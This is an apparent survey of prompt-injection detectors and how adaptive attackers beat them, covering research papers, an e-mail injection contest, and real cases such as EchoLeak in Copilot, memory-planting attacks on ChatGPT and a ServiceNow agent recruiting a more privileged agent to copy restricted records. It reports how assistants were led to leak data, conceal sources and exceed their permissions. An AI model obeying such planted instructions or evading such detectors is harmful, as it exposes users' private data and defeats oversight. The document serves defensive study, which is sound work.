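The two secret-based designs look for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. In *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a second language model receives the document before the assistant does, along with an order to repeat a secret word and ignore everything else. If the model doesn't repeat the word, something in the document has probably diverted it, and the detector raises an alarm. The defender chooses the word at random, so an attacker can't supply it in advance.

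Earlier detectors of this kind used an ordinary language model and missed up to 21% of some attacks. Liu and colleagues trained their detector's model to be unusually easy to divert, so that an injection would stop it from repeating the secret word and be detected. The training alternated between two steps. First, a program searched for injections that would take over the assistant but still let the detector's model repeat the word. Then the researchers adjusted that model to catch those injections. The finished detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It also did well against three adaptive attacks that the researchers designed themselves, assuming that the attacker knew everything except the word.

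Nasr and colleagues attacked Liu and colleagues' detector with a model that they trained on its own successes and failures. The assistant was given one of two tasks, judging whether a text was positive or negative or judging whether it was spam, and the attack had to make it do the other. The assistant did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an assistant with no defence, and the detector missed the attack every time. The successful texts redefined the assistant's task without openly replacing it. Liu and colleagues had found a related weakness, that their detector worked less well when the attacker wanted the same kind of task as the user and only changed the answer.

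*MELON*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), starts from the observation that an assistant under an attacker's control no longer bases its actions on the user's request. MELON runs the assistant twice on the same material, once with the real request and once with a neutral one, such as a request for a summary. Summarising a document doesn't require sending an e-mail, so if the assistant tries to send the same e-mail in both runs, the instruction must have come from the document. MELON compares only the actions, because the accompanying text can vary, and it stores every action from the neutral run in case the injection takes effect earlier there than in the real run. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, combining MELON with a defence that modifies the prompt kept the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.32%.

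In tests with an assistant that ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search program beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with a full description of it. The program found texts that took effect during the user's real task but stayed inactive during the summary. Internet Explorer's filter failed similarly, because the browser could interpret text differently from the filter.

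MELON seemed to hinder the human contestants. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That drop is large even for such an erratic measure, but the contestants still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON.

### Two other tests and what they counted

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had beaten eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with an attack success rate above 50% against each. They measured success as the share of 100 test cases in which the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, for example to make a payment. In the data-theft cases, the agent had to both collect the data and send it.

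The agents ran on two small open models, and the attacker had full access to the inner workings of the agent and the defence. With that access, a program can calculate a string that pushes the agent towards the attacker's goal and the detector towards classifying the input as harmless. Without any defence, one of the agents had obeyed only 9% of the plain injections. Much of the rise to over 50% must therefore have come from stronger control over the agent, so the success rate alone doesn't measure how badly the detectors did.

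Zhan and colleagues also measured detection separately. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the plain injections. After the researchers adapted the attacks to it, it caught 1% of those aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. Another filter, which flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability, caught 65% of the calculated strings, which are often gibberish. When the researchers switched to a method that produces readable strings, the filter caught 1%. They tested each defence alone and acknowledged that a combination might be stronger.

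Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors. Their "attack success rate" is the share of altered attacks that a detector labelled harmless, which makes it a false-negative rate. The researchers started with 476 known injections and changed them in two ways. They altered the characters by twelve fixed methods, and they altered the words by eight methods that used the detector's responses to choose the next change. The table gives the average for each detector:

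| Detector | Missed after changes to characters | Missed after changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil | 88% | 15% |

The sixth detector, from Nvidia, covers only jailbreaks, and it missed 73% and 65% of the altered ones.

The detectors had different weaknesses. Prompt Guard almost always recognised an attack after changes to the words but usually missed one after changes to the characters, while Protect AI's second version did better with changes to characters than to words. An attacker who knows which detector is running can choose the kind of change it is more likely to miss. Operators can fix some of these gaps, for instance by restoring unusual characters to their normal form before scanning, and Protect AI's improvement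 between versions suggests that makers can reduce them too. Changes of wording are harder to undo because there is no normal form to restore.

### What a real attacker can see

The search program received the detector's score after every try. An attacker who e-mails a stranger's assistant will not see those scores, but Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are free to download, so the attacker can run a copy and read its scores. The program that bypassed Chrome's XSS Auditor on 73% of vulnerabilities had a similar advantage, because it was written with access to the Auditor's source code.

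Commercial detectors may return only a verdict, as Azure Prompt Shield does. Hackett and colleagues therefore used Protect AI's open detector to work out which words in an injection mattered most, then attacked Prompt Shield with that information. This raised the success rates of seven of the eight word-changing methods by up to ten percentage points. The open detector was an imperfect guide, but the attacks had already succeeded more than 60% of the time without it.

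The attacker also has to guess which detector and assistant the victim uses, and perhaps what the victim will ask the assistant to do. A wrong guess can weaken the attack. Zhan and colleagues tried each of their attacks on the other defences, and most worked best against the defence they were tailored to. A widely used product removes much of this uncertainty, because the attacker can open an account and practise on the same system. As with Internet Explorer's filter, the attacker can practise in private, so the defender doesn't see the failed attempts.

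Computing power was less of an obstacle than the study's assumptions suggest. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take to break it. The search typically found a working attack within a few dozen tries and made little progress after 100 or 200. Each try meant running an assistant and paying to use Gemini, which anyone with a worthwhile target could afford. The training used against DataSentinel took more resources and expertise. Attackers are also getting better tools. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that models resisted injections less well as the attacking model became more capable.

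Many attackers won't adapt to the detector. Someone who plants the same text on a thousand web pages is testing it much as a static test would. Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors are worth having against such unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and called them a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence.

### Newer detectors

A test from October 2026 quantifies that judgement. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called BrowseSafe-Guard, mostly on injections they had found on real websites. They paired each page containing an injection with the same page without it, so that the detector couldn't succeed by learning to recognise topics or layouts.

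They then used it to protect a web-browsing agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice in its place. The attacker began with an existing injection and could revise it up to 63 times, using what the agent had done on the previous try. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks in which the attacker had succeeded by each point:

| Tries | Without the detector | With the detector |
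|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original injection) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections and cut the success rate of a single unrevised attack by about two-thirds. When the attacker had 64 tries, the detector cut the success rate by only a tenth. It helped somewhat more when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a setting, rather than just give a different answer. For those attacks, it lowered the success rate after 64 tries from 82% to 67%.

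The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and using it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%. The protection may justify these drawbacks for an operator mainly worried about mass-produced injections, but it does not justify them against an attacker who will try 64 times.

*WARD* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a web-agent detector trained against an attacking program, with each updated in response to the other. It reports near-perfect detection on unfamiliar benchmarks and an attack success rate of 0% in a test of realistic deployments. This training should produce a stronger detector than training on a fixed list of attacks would. But DataSentinel was trained the same way and also did well against adaptive attacks in its makers' tests, then did worse when other researchers attacked it with a different method. WARD's results would be stronger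 evidence if the detector also held up against attacks by outside researchers.

### Injections that read like office mail

Nasr and colleagues observed that many of the attacks that beat the four ordinary detectors showed no clear intention to override the user. They read like the routine notes and procedures in office calendars and inboxes. A detector could catch them only by flagging such text in general, which would include a great many real notes.

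More training examples may not solve this, because the text often doesn't show whether a request is an attack. For example, a calendar entry might ask whoever handles it to notify a colleague at a given address. The request is ordinary if the organiser wrote it and the colleague exists, but it is an attack if an outsider wrote it and owns the address. To tell the two cases apart, a detector would need to know who wrote the entry, who owns the address and what the user has asked the assistant to do. The detectors in these tests mostly received only the text.

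Larger models show the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Chen and colleagues asked several leading models whether web pages contained an injection, as half of them did. Given the pages' HTML, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% of the clean pages, and its overall accuracy implies that it missed 3% to 4% of the injections. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% but missed about 20%. These were fixed attacks that nobody had revised to resemble the harmless pages.

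### What a fast filter cannot compute

Experiments can show that particular detectors fail, but not that every possible detector must fail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof makes three main assumptions. The first is that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects and cannot examine the model's internal workings. The second is that harmless prompts are too varied for the filter to keep a list of them. The third is that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.

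A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver takes a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n.

As far as anyone knows, the solver has to do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's maker chose *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and knowing them provides a shortcut. If *t* is a billion and *n* is 2,048 binary digits long, the solver needs a billion steps and the maker needs about three thousand.

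Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside harmless-looking text. A program that writes text makes a series of random choices between plausible next words. The proof replaces those random choices with an encrypted request whose key is the solution to the puzzle. Encrypted data looks random, so the resulting text looks like any other text from the same program. The model in the proof recovers the choices from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. The filter can't detect the request without solving the puzzle, which takes longer than the filter has to run.

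If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key for encrypting messages to it, the proof no longer requires the filter to be faster than the model. It then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, which is roughly every filter that anyone could use in practice. Ball and colleagues also extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, as long as the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

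None of this gives an error rate for a real detector. The theorem shows that some models can't be protected in this way, and the model in the proof is designed to decode secret messages. An assistant that doesn't decode such messages is not open to this attack, and a company that trained its own assistant has less reason to suspect that it decodes them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but add that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

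The assumption about speed, at least, is realistic. Even the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 is tiny compared with the assistants it protects, because it has to scan everything quickly. The altered characters in the tests by Hackett and colleagues exploit a crude version of the same gap, since a large model can often understand text that a small detector cannot. An operator could close the gap by using a more capable model as the judge, but *Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026) showed that the text a judge inspects can steer it too.

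Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, and theirs holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a complicated business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers. Some harms, such as the leak of a secret, are much easier to define. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a check in ordinary program code stopped the model's secrets from leaking in all 15,000 attacks against that check.

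## Injected instructions that wait in mailboxes, memories and records

An instruction e-mailed to a stranger's assistant sits in the mailbox until the assistant reads it. The attacker can't tell when that will be, or what the user will have asked for by then. Chrome's XSS Auditor did not try to catch stored scripts, but a prompt-injection detector can't ignore stored text, because most of what an assistant reads comes from storage. Between December 2024 and April 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations ran a public contest that tested detectors against injected instructions sent by e-mail.

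### A contest in a simulated mailbox

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a simulated user whose assistant could read a mailbox and send e-mail. Each contestant wrote an e-mail to this user and tried to make the assistant send a particular message, which the user had not requested, to an outside address. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the e-mail, the detector did not flag it, and the assistant then used its sending tool with the right address and content.

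The contest had four levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten messages, and the contestant's e-mail was always among them. In the other two, the user asked about a topic and a search program picked the ten most relevant messages, so the contestant's e-mail was included only if it ranked among those ten. At the highest level, the assistant also had to find a profit forecast in somebody else's e-mail and include it in the message.

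In the contest, 839 people made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different texts. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Contestants knew how each defence worked, and after every attempt they learned which conditions they had met, though they never saw the assistant's reply. The organisers also explained how each level selected its e-mails, which a real attacker would have to guess.

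In the first round, the assistant retrieved about 362,000 of the 371,000 submitted e-mails, and about 180,000 of those went unflagged. Only 7,200 of these made the assistant use its sending tool, and about 3,000 met every condition, less than 1% of submissions.

The e-mails that detectors flagged made the assistant use the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which wording that gets past a detector is less likely to influence the assistant. Biswas found no such trade-off in tests of injected documents. The contest's figures may exaggerate the trade-off, because contestants sometimes submitted harmless text to see how a detector would react, and those submissions count as unflagged e-mails that failed.

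### What each detector caught

The organisers compared three detectors. Prompt Shields is a commercial Microsoft classifier that judges the text alone. Microsoft announced its general release three months before the contest (Shao, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*). Microsoft (2025) says it trained the classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it continually. TaskTracker checks a language model's internal activity before and after the model processes the e-mails for signs that it has taken on a different task. The third detector was a judge instructed to flag any e-mail that tried to change what the assistant was doing.

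After the contest, the researchers ran all three on every text that had made an assistant use its sending tool, whether or not a detector had flagged it at the time. This excluded the harmless probes. The table shows the share of these working attacks that each detector caught:

| Detector | First round (25,323 attacks) | Second round (3,688 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
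| Prompt Shields, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The judge missed about 150 of the first-round attacks, and the original Prompt Shields missed about 10,000. Combining the judge with Prompt Shields and TaskTracker, so that an e-mail was flagged if any of the three detected an attack, reduced the number missed to about 50.

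The order reverses for false positives. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 real e-mails from the Enron collection, at the settings used in the contest. Prompt Shields flagged none of them. TaskTracker flagged 4.0% or 5.7%, depending on the model it used, and the judge flagged 5.0%. Together the detectors flagged 10.0%, which the researchers concede is too many for a working product without further adjustment.

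The table also mixes attacks written against different defences, so it does not show how well each detector worked against people trying to beat it. At the highest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that attacked Prompt Shields eventually bypassed it. The figure was 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defences combined.

Teams that succeeded in the first round had first failed an average of 89 times against Prompt Shields, 159 times against TaskTracker and 506 times against the judge. The counts varied enormously, and the averages exclude teams that gave up. Against a real mailbox, 506 failures would mean sending 506 suspicious e-mails to the same person, unless the attacker could practise on their own account.

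For the second round, the organisers updated Prompt Shields, rewrote the judge's instructions and blocked close paraphrases of attacks that had worked before. With all the defences running and GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, nobody succeeded, even though the attackers knew which defences they faced. This is a better result for detection than anything Nasr and colleagues found.

The result has limits. At least three teams beat the full set of defences when the assistant ran on Phi-3, so some of the resistance came from GPT-4o-mini itself. The round lasted five weeks and tested only whether attackers could make the assistant send an unrequested e-mail, which is easier to define than most of the harm an assistant can do. The organisers had also made all their changes at once, so they could not tell which had helped. Both versions of Prompt Shields caught fewer of the second-round attacks than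 of the first, which suggests that the contestants had improved as well.

As in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, many of the successful e-mails looked like office mail. One read like a colleague's reminder about an overdue confirmation. The harmless messages in the simulated mailbox also contained many requests, such as a student asking a professor to review a thesis draft.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, while the contest was running, researchers at Aim Security found that the same disguise worked on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mail, files and chats, and an outsider could steal some of that material by sending one e-mail. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the e-mail, even if the victim never clicked on anything.

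Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past each of Copilot's protections:

1. An injection classifier was supposed to stop hostile text from reaching the model. The e-mail addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier passed it.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, because a link can carry stolen data in its address. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but not some others that the chat window also accepted.
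3. A Content Security Policy told the browser to load images only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from anywhere on request. The browser loaded an "image" through that service automatically, and the request delivered the data to the attacker.
4. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The e-mail told its recipient never to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

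The e-mail also covered a range of common office topics, so that many different questions would lead Copilot to retrieve it.

Ravia does not blame the classifier's failure on carelessness, because an e-mail like this is hard to recognise as an injection. Its instructions would make sense to a human reader, and good collections of real injections to train on are scarce. Aim Security sells protection for AI systems, so it stood to gain from calling existing protection inadequate. But Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

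Only the first of the four failures was in a detector. Like Internet Explorer's XSS filter, the link filter failed because it parsed text differently from the software that displayed it. Developers can fix such a filter by covering the remaining ways to write a link, but they can't fix a detector this way because they can't list every way to phrase a request.

The repair took about five months. Aim reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who thought this was very slow and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty. Microsoft made the final change on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly in June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected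 no customers, and Aim knew of none.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips the troublesome links and images from outside mail. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers an option to keep outside mail away from Copilot in some situations, and neither measure depends on recognising an injection.

A similar attack affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an e-mail told the assistant to look for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request to that website came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and employer might have had no record of it. A company that watches its own network for missed injections could therefore miss this kind. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after learning of it, and there was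 no sign of a campaign against the public.

### Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

Copilot had to retrieve the EchoLeak e-mail before the e-mail could do any harm. An injection saved in an assistant's memory can keep working without the original being retrieved again. Radware's *ZombieAgent* demonstrates this with ChatGPT. The user shared a file that looked legitimate, and ChatGPT saved the instructions inside it to its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task, which was to leak sensitive data in this demonstration, before answering any question, even in a new chat.

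The security firm Radware reported its findings to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, according to SecurityWeek. A detector that scanned incoming files could have caught this injection only when the file arrived, because in every later conversation the instruction came from the assistant's own notes.

Training a model to ignore outside instructions does not reliably keep false information out of its memory either. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* on MemGhost, an attack that plants false memories through an e-mail. A model with that training still saved the false information in 49% of cases. This may be because a false statement about the user need not look like an instruction.

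Businesses already do something similar to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind buttons for summarising a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already typed in to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

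In XSS terms, this attack begins as reflected, because the text travels in the link the user clicks, and ends as stored. It is also hard to detect, because the text arrives as the user's own message and users do ask assistants to remember things.

Microsoft did not report how many memories the links had changed. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier reports in Copilot. Every company involved was a real business, and each hid its instruction behind a helpful-looking button or link. But all the prompts contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", so Microsoft could suggest finding them with a simple keyword search, which should work until someone has a reason to avoid those keywords.

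### A ticket that a more powerful agent reads

In these cases the attacker was an outsider, but a stored injection can also come from a colleague. Companies use ServiceNow's software to record faults and requests as tickets, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni published its researcher Aaron Costello's attack on this system.

Costello set up an account that could create tickets but could not read anyone else's, and used it to put an instruction in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to handle the ticket. This agent was meant to read and categorise tickets and could not carry out the instruction alone, so it recruited a second agent that could also change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-privileged account could read them.

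This worked because Now Assist agents normally act with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, not those of whoever wrote the text. Similarly, in MITRE's sign-up form, one user's text runs in another user's browser. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to send records out by e-mail. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

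ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and ServiceNow clarified its documentation. Costello agreed in a way, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". By default, agents that a company publishes in the same place join one team and can find each other, often without the administrators realising. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors agents, recommends separating them and having a person approve sensitive actions. MIT's AI Agent Index classes the finding as research into a risk, not as an incident.

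AppOmni tested configurations and did not measure a detection rate, so the case provides little evidence of how good ServiceNow's detector is in general. But it shows that a single miss can do a lot of damage. The ticket would have been nearly harmless if the person who opened it had permissions as limited as those of the person who wrote it.

### Scanning text when it arrives

A company can scan stored text when it arrives, when an assistant reads it, or both. Microsoft has added scanning on arrival to its e-mail security product, Defender for Office 365. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that the feature entered public preview in July 2026, with general release planned for September. The feature treats an e-mail containing an injection as phishing and quarantines it before it reaches the mailbox.

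A scanner that checks e-mail before an assistant reads it has to check each message only once, however often the assistant reads it afterwards, and a quarantined message can't influence any answer. A delay of a few seconds matters little to e-mail, so the detector can be slower and more accurate than a live conversation would allow.

A scanner that checks e-mail on arrival has to classify each message before anyone has asked the assistant to do anything with it. Suppose an e-mail from a supplier contains a request to send the latest order figures to a new address. If the assistant only writes summaries, the request can't do much harm. If an employee later tells the assistant to deal with all outstanding requests and lets it send mail, the same request could cause a leak. When the message is scanned, there is no way to tell which of these will happen, and the company may not have given the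 assistant a sending tool yet.

Items that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. In the ServiceNow attack, the restricted ticket was ordinary data, and neither agent could have done the damage alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes EchoLeak the same way, as a combination of an outsider's e-mail, Copilot's access to company data, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out. A scanner checking the e-mail on arrival could have inspected only the first of these.

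An attacker could also split the instruction across several e-mails, much as some attacks on Chrome's filter split a script between two pieces of a visitor's text. A scan that checks each e-mail separately on arrival would never examine the whole instruction. The Microsoft contest did not test this, because each submission was a single e-mail.

As with mutation XSS, the text that takes effect may differ from the text that passed the check. Adversa AI's August 2026 report *Zero-click Grok data theft* describes an extreme case in which instructions reached the Grok and Gemini assistants encrypted, so a scanner could not read them, and the assistants decrypted them.

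Finally, a company needs a scanner on every route by which injected instructions can arrive. Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user can access, so Office 365 IT Pros advises companies to make sure their licences cover every shared mailbox that receives outside mail. Even then, a mail scanner would not have checked the ticket that Costello wrote while logged in to ServiceNow, or a file that a user gave directly to ChatGPT.

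### Scanning text when the assistant reads it

A detector that runs at reading time has more information, including the user's request, all the items the assistant has retrieved and the tools the assistant can use. It can also check mail, tickets, files and saved memories at a single point, however they arrived.

The contest offers some evidence that knowing the user's task helps a detector. TaskTracker, which measures how far the e-mails pull a model away from that task, caught more attacks than Prompt Shields in both rounds. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so the task may not explain the whole gap. The judge saw only the e-mails, but its first-round instructions said that the assistant's job was to summarise them, which made almost any instruction to the assistant suspicious. If the assistant had broader duties, a judge would have less reason to suspect an instruction.

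Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future detectors should check whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the action. When an e-mail arrives, a detector can check only the first of these, and EchoLeak showed how an attacker can make an instruction meant for the assistant appear to address the user.

Reading-time scans cost more because assistants read the same items repeatedly. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees who each receive 50 e-mails a day and ask their assistant 20 questions, with the assistant retrieving ten e-mails for each question. These figures are invented, and the scanning times are the ones that Li and Liu measured for PIGuard and GPT-4o:

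| When the company scans | E-mails to scan per day | Processing time with PIGuard | Processing time with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 50,000 | 13 minutes | 110 hours |
| On reading | 200,000 | 50 minutes | 439 hours |

The company could spread this work over many machines or give the judge all ten e-mails at once, but the user would still have to wait for an answer while the judge ran.

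False positives accumulate too. The contest's judge wrongly flagged 5% of the Enron e-mails. If it did the same here and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten harmless e-mails would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The assistant could leave out any flagged e-mail, but it would then sometimes omit the one the user was asking about. The judge could also wrongly flag the same e-mail every time the assistant retrieved it.

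Saving each verdict and reusing it would reduce both computation and repeated alarms. But a saved verdict reflects an earlier question and set of tools, so reusing it gives up the main advantage of scanning at reading time. One compromise is to scan everything on arrival with a detector that needs little compute, and run a more compute-intensive one only when the assistant is about to do something with consequences, such as sending a message. Most questions never lead to such an action. This would not have stopped EchoLeak, though, because Copilot leaked the data by displaying an answer.

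### Old text and new detectors

An injection that gets past a detector can stay in a mailbox for months. In that time the company may change its assistant, and text that failed against one model can succeed against another. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the e-mails on models that no contestant had been able to target. The e-mails triggered the forbidden tool in 58% of cases with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini and 23% with GPT-5. Those models are now well out of date, and the declining rates suggest that stronger models resist better. But each upgrade exposes the new model to every stored injection, with no further work by the attacker.

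Defenders also get another chance to catch a stored injection, because it does nothing until an assistant reads it. A company that improves its detector can rescan old mail and remove injections the earlier version missed. The rescan can run overnight, using a model that would be too slow during a conversation. By contrast, once a browser had run a script that its XSS filter missed, improving the filter could not undo the damage.

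The contest's figures give an idea of how much rescanning might achieve. The original Prompt Shields missed about 10,000 of the 25,323 working attacks from the first round. The updated version missed about 8,200, so rescanning with it would have left most of them in place. Rescanning with the judge would have left about 150, but it would also have flagged one in 20 harmless messages in a mailbox like Enron's. Replacing a detector with a different kind may therefore help much more than updating it.

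A rescan comes too late for any message that an assistant has already acted on. Copilot was vulnerable to EchoLeak for at least the four months between the flaw's discovery and its repair, and any attacker who had found it independently could have used it immediately. Microsoft's option to keep outside mail away from Copilot has the advantage of covering messages that no detector has recognised as hostile, and Office 365 IT Pros notes that it also applies to messages already in the mailbox.

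An assistant's saved memories are easier to inspect than a mailbox because there are fewer memories than messages. Microsoft advises users to look through what their assistant has saved and delete anything they don't remember asking for, which most assistants allow. Microsoft also admits that people may not suspect a problem or know how to check. A planted preference for one supplier can look just like a preference the user really has.

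Microsoft's suggested search for links that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory can go back 30 days, but the memories those links create may last much longer. Deleting the original e-mail or file doesn't necessarily remove what the assistant saved after reading it. To undo the damage, a company also needs a record of which memories came from which source, so that it can delete them together.

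## Browser agents measured with and without detection

A browser agent is an assistant that operates a web browser for its user, so any page it opens can contain an injection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and offers several such agents, has published since November 2025 how often injections succeed against its models with its safeguards off and on. Each comparison uses the same model and the same kind of attacker, so the difference should come from the safeguards. These results are the strongest evidence for detection so far.

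The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Opus 4.6 and later models were set to reason at length before acting.

| Model and setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Program combining known techniques | 100 | 8.0% / not reported | 1.4% / not reported |
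| Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive program | 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Professionals who had attacked Opus 4.7 | 10 | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.5% / 3.9% |
| Opus 5, browser | The same professionals' attacks | 10 | 3.7% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | Attacks also found against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.6% / 9.1% | 0% / 0% |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only injections the model came across while browsing. The company wrote that a 1% success rate would still be a "meaningful risk".

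The Opus 4.6 figures are for computer use, in which the model looks at a screen and clicks. The attacker was Shade, a program from the security firm Gray Swan that searches for attacks, learns from its results and draws on ideas from human testers. Anthropic expected lower rates in real use, because the test scenarios were simple and the model could always find the injection. Later versions of the test had 14 scenarios, and the percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14.

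By Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models almost never failed its older browser test. The company therefore worked with professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, and collected their attacks in 129 new scenarios. The red-teamers attacked Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the attacks on its other models. It used the same 129 scenarios for Opus 5 in July 2026 and a set of 110 for Fable 5.1 in September.

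### What the safeguards contained

For Opus 4.5, the safeguards were classifiers that scanned all untrusted content for commands, including in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flagged a command, the system adjusted the model's behaviour. The version Anthropic first shipped with its Chrome extension cut the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Anthropic then improved both the classifiers and the response to a flagged command, which lowered the rate to 1.4%. With the same improvements, the rates for three other Claude models were 80% to 86% lower than without safeguards.

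By the time of Opus 4.8, the company was relying on probes like Fomin's, which read the model's internal activity. The impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues does not directly cover such probes, because it assumes a filter without access to that activity.

For Opus 5, Anthropic tested the browser agent in "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier. An attack has to get past both the probes, which inspect incoming content, and the second classifier, which inspects the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* stressed that the zero in the table holds only with auto mode on.

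The second classifier can block a dangerous action without recognising an injection, so the zero does not measure injection detection alone. The company's browser agent, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, but the July and September results do not include a browser test with only the probes on. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with the safeguards tested at its release and 0.08% of the time in auto mode (one success in 1,290 attempts). The second classifier may explain that improvement, but the probes could also have changed between the two tests.

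Tests in other settings do isolate the probes' effect. When Opus 5 worked on code, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts without the probes and 0.18% with them, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell from 13 of 40 to 4. In computer use, the success rate fell from 0.54% to 0.25%, but Shade succeeded in one of 14 scenarios with or without the probes.

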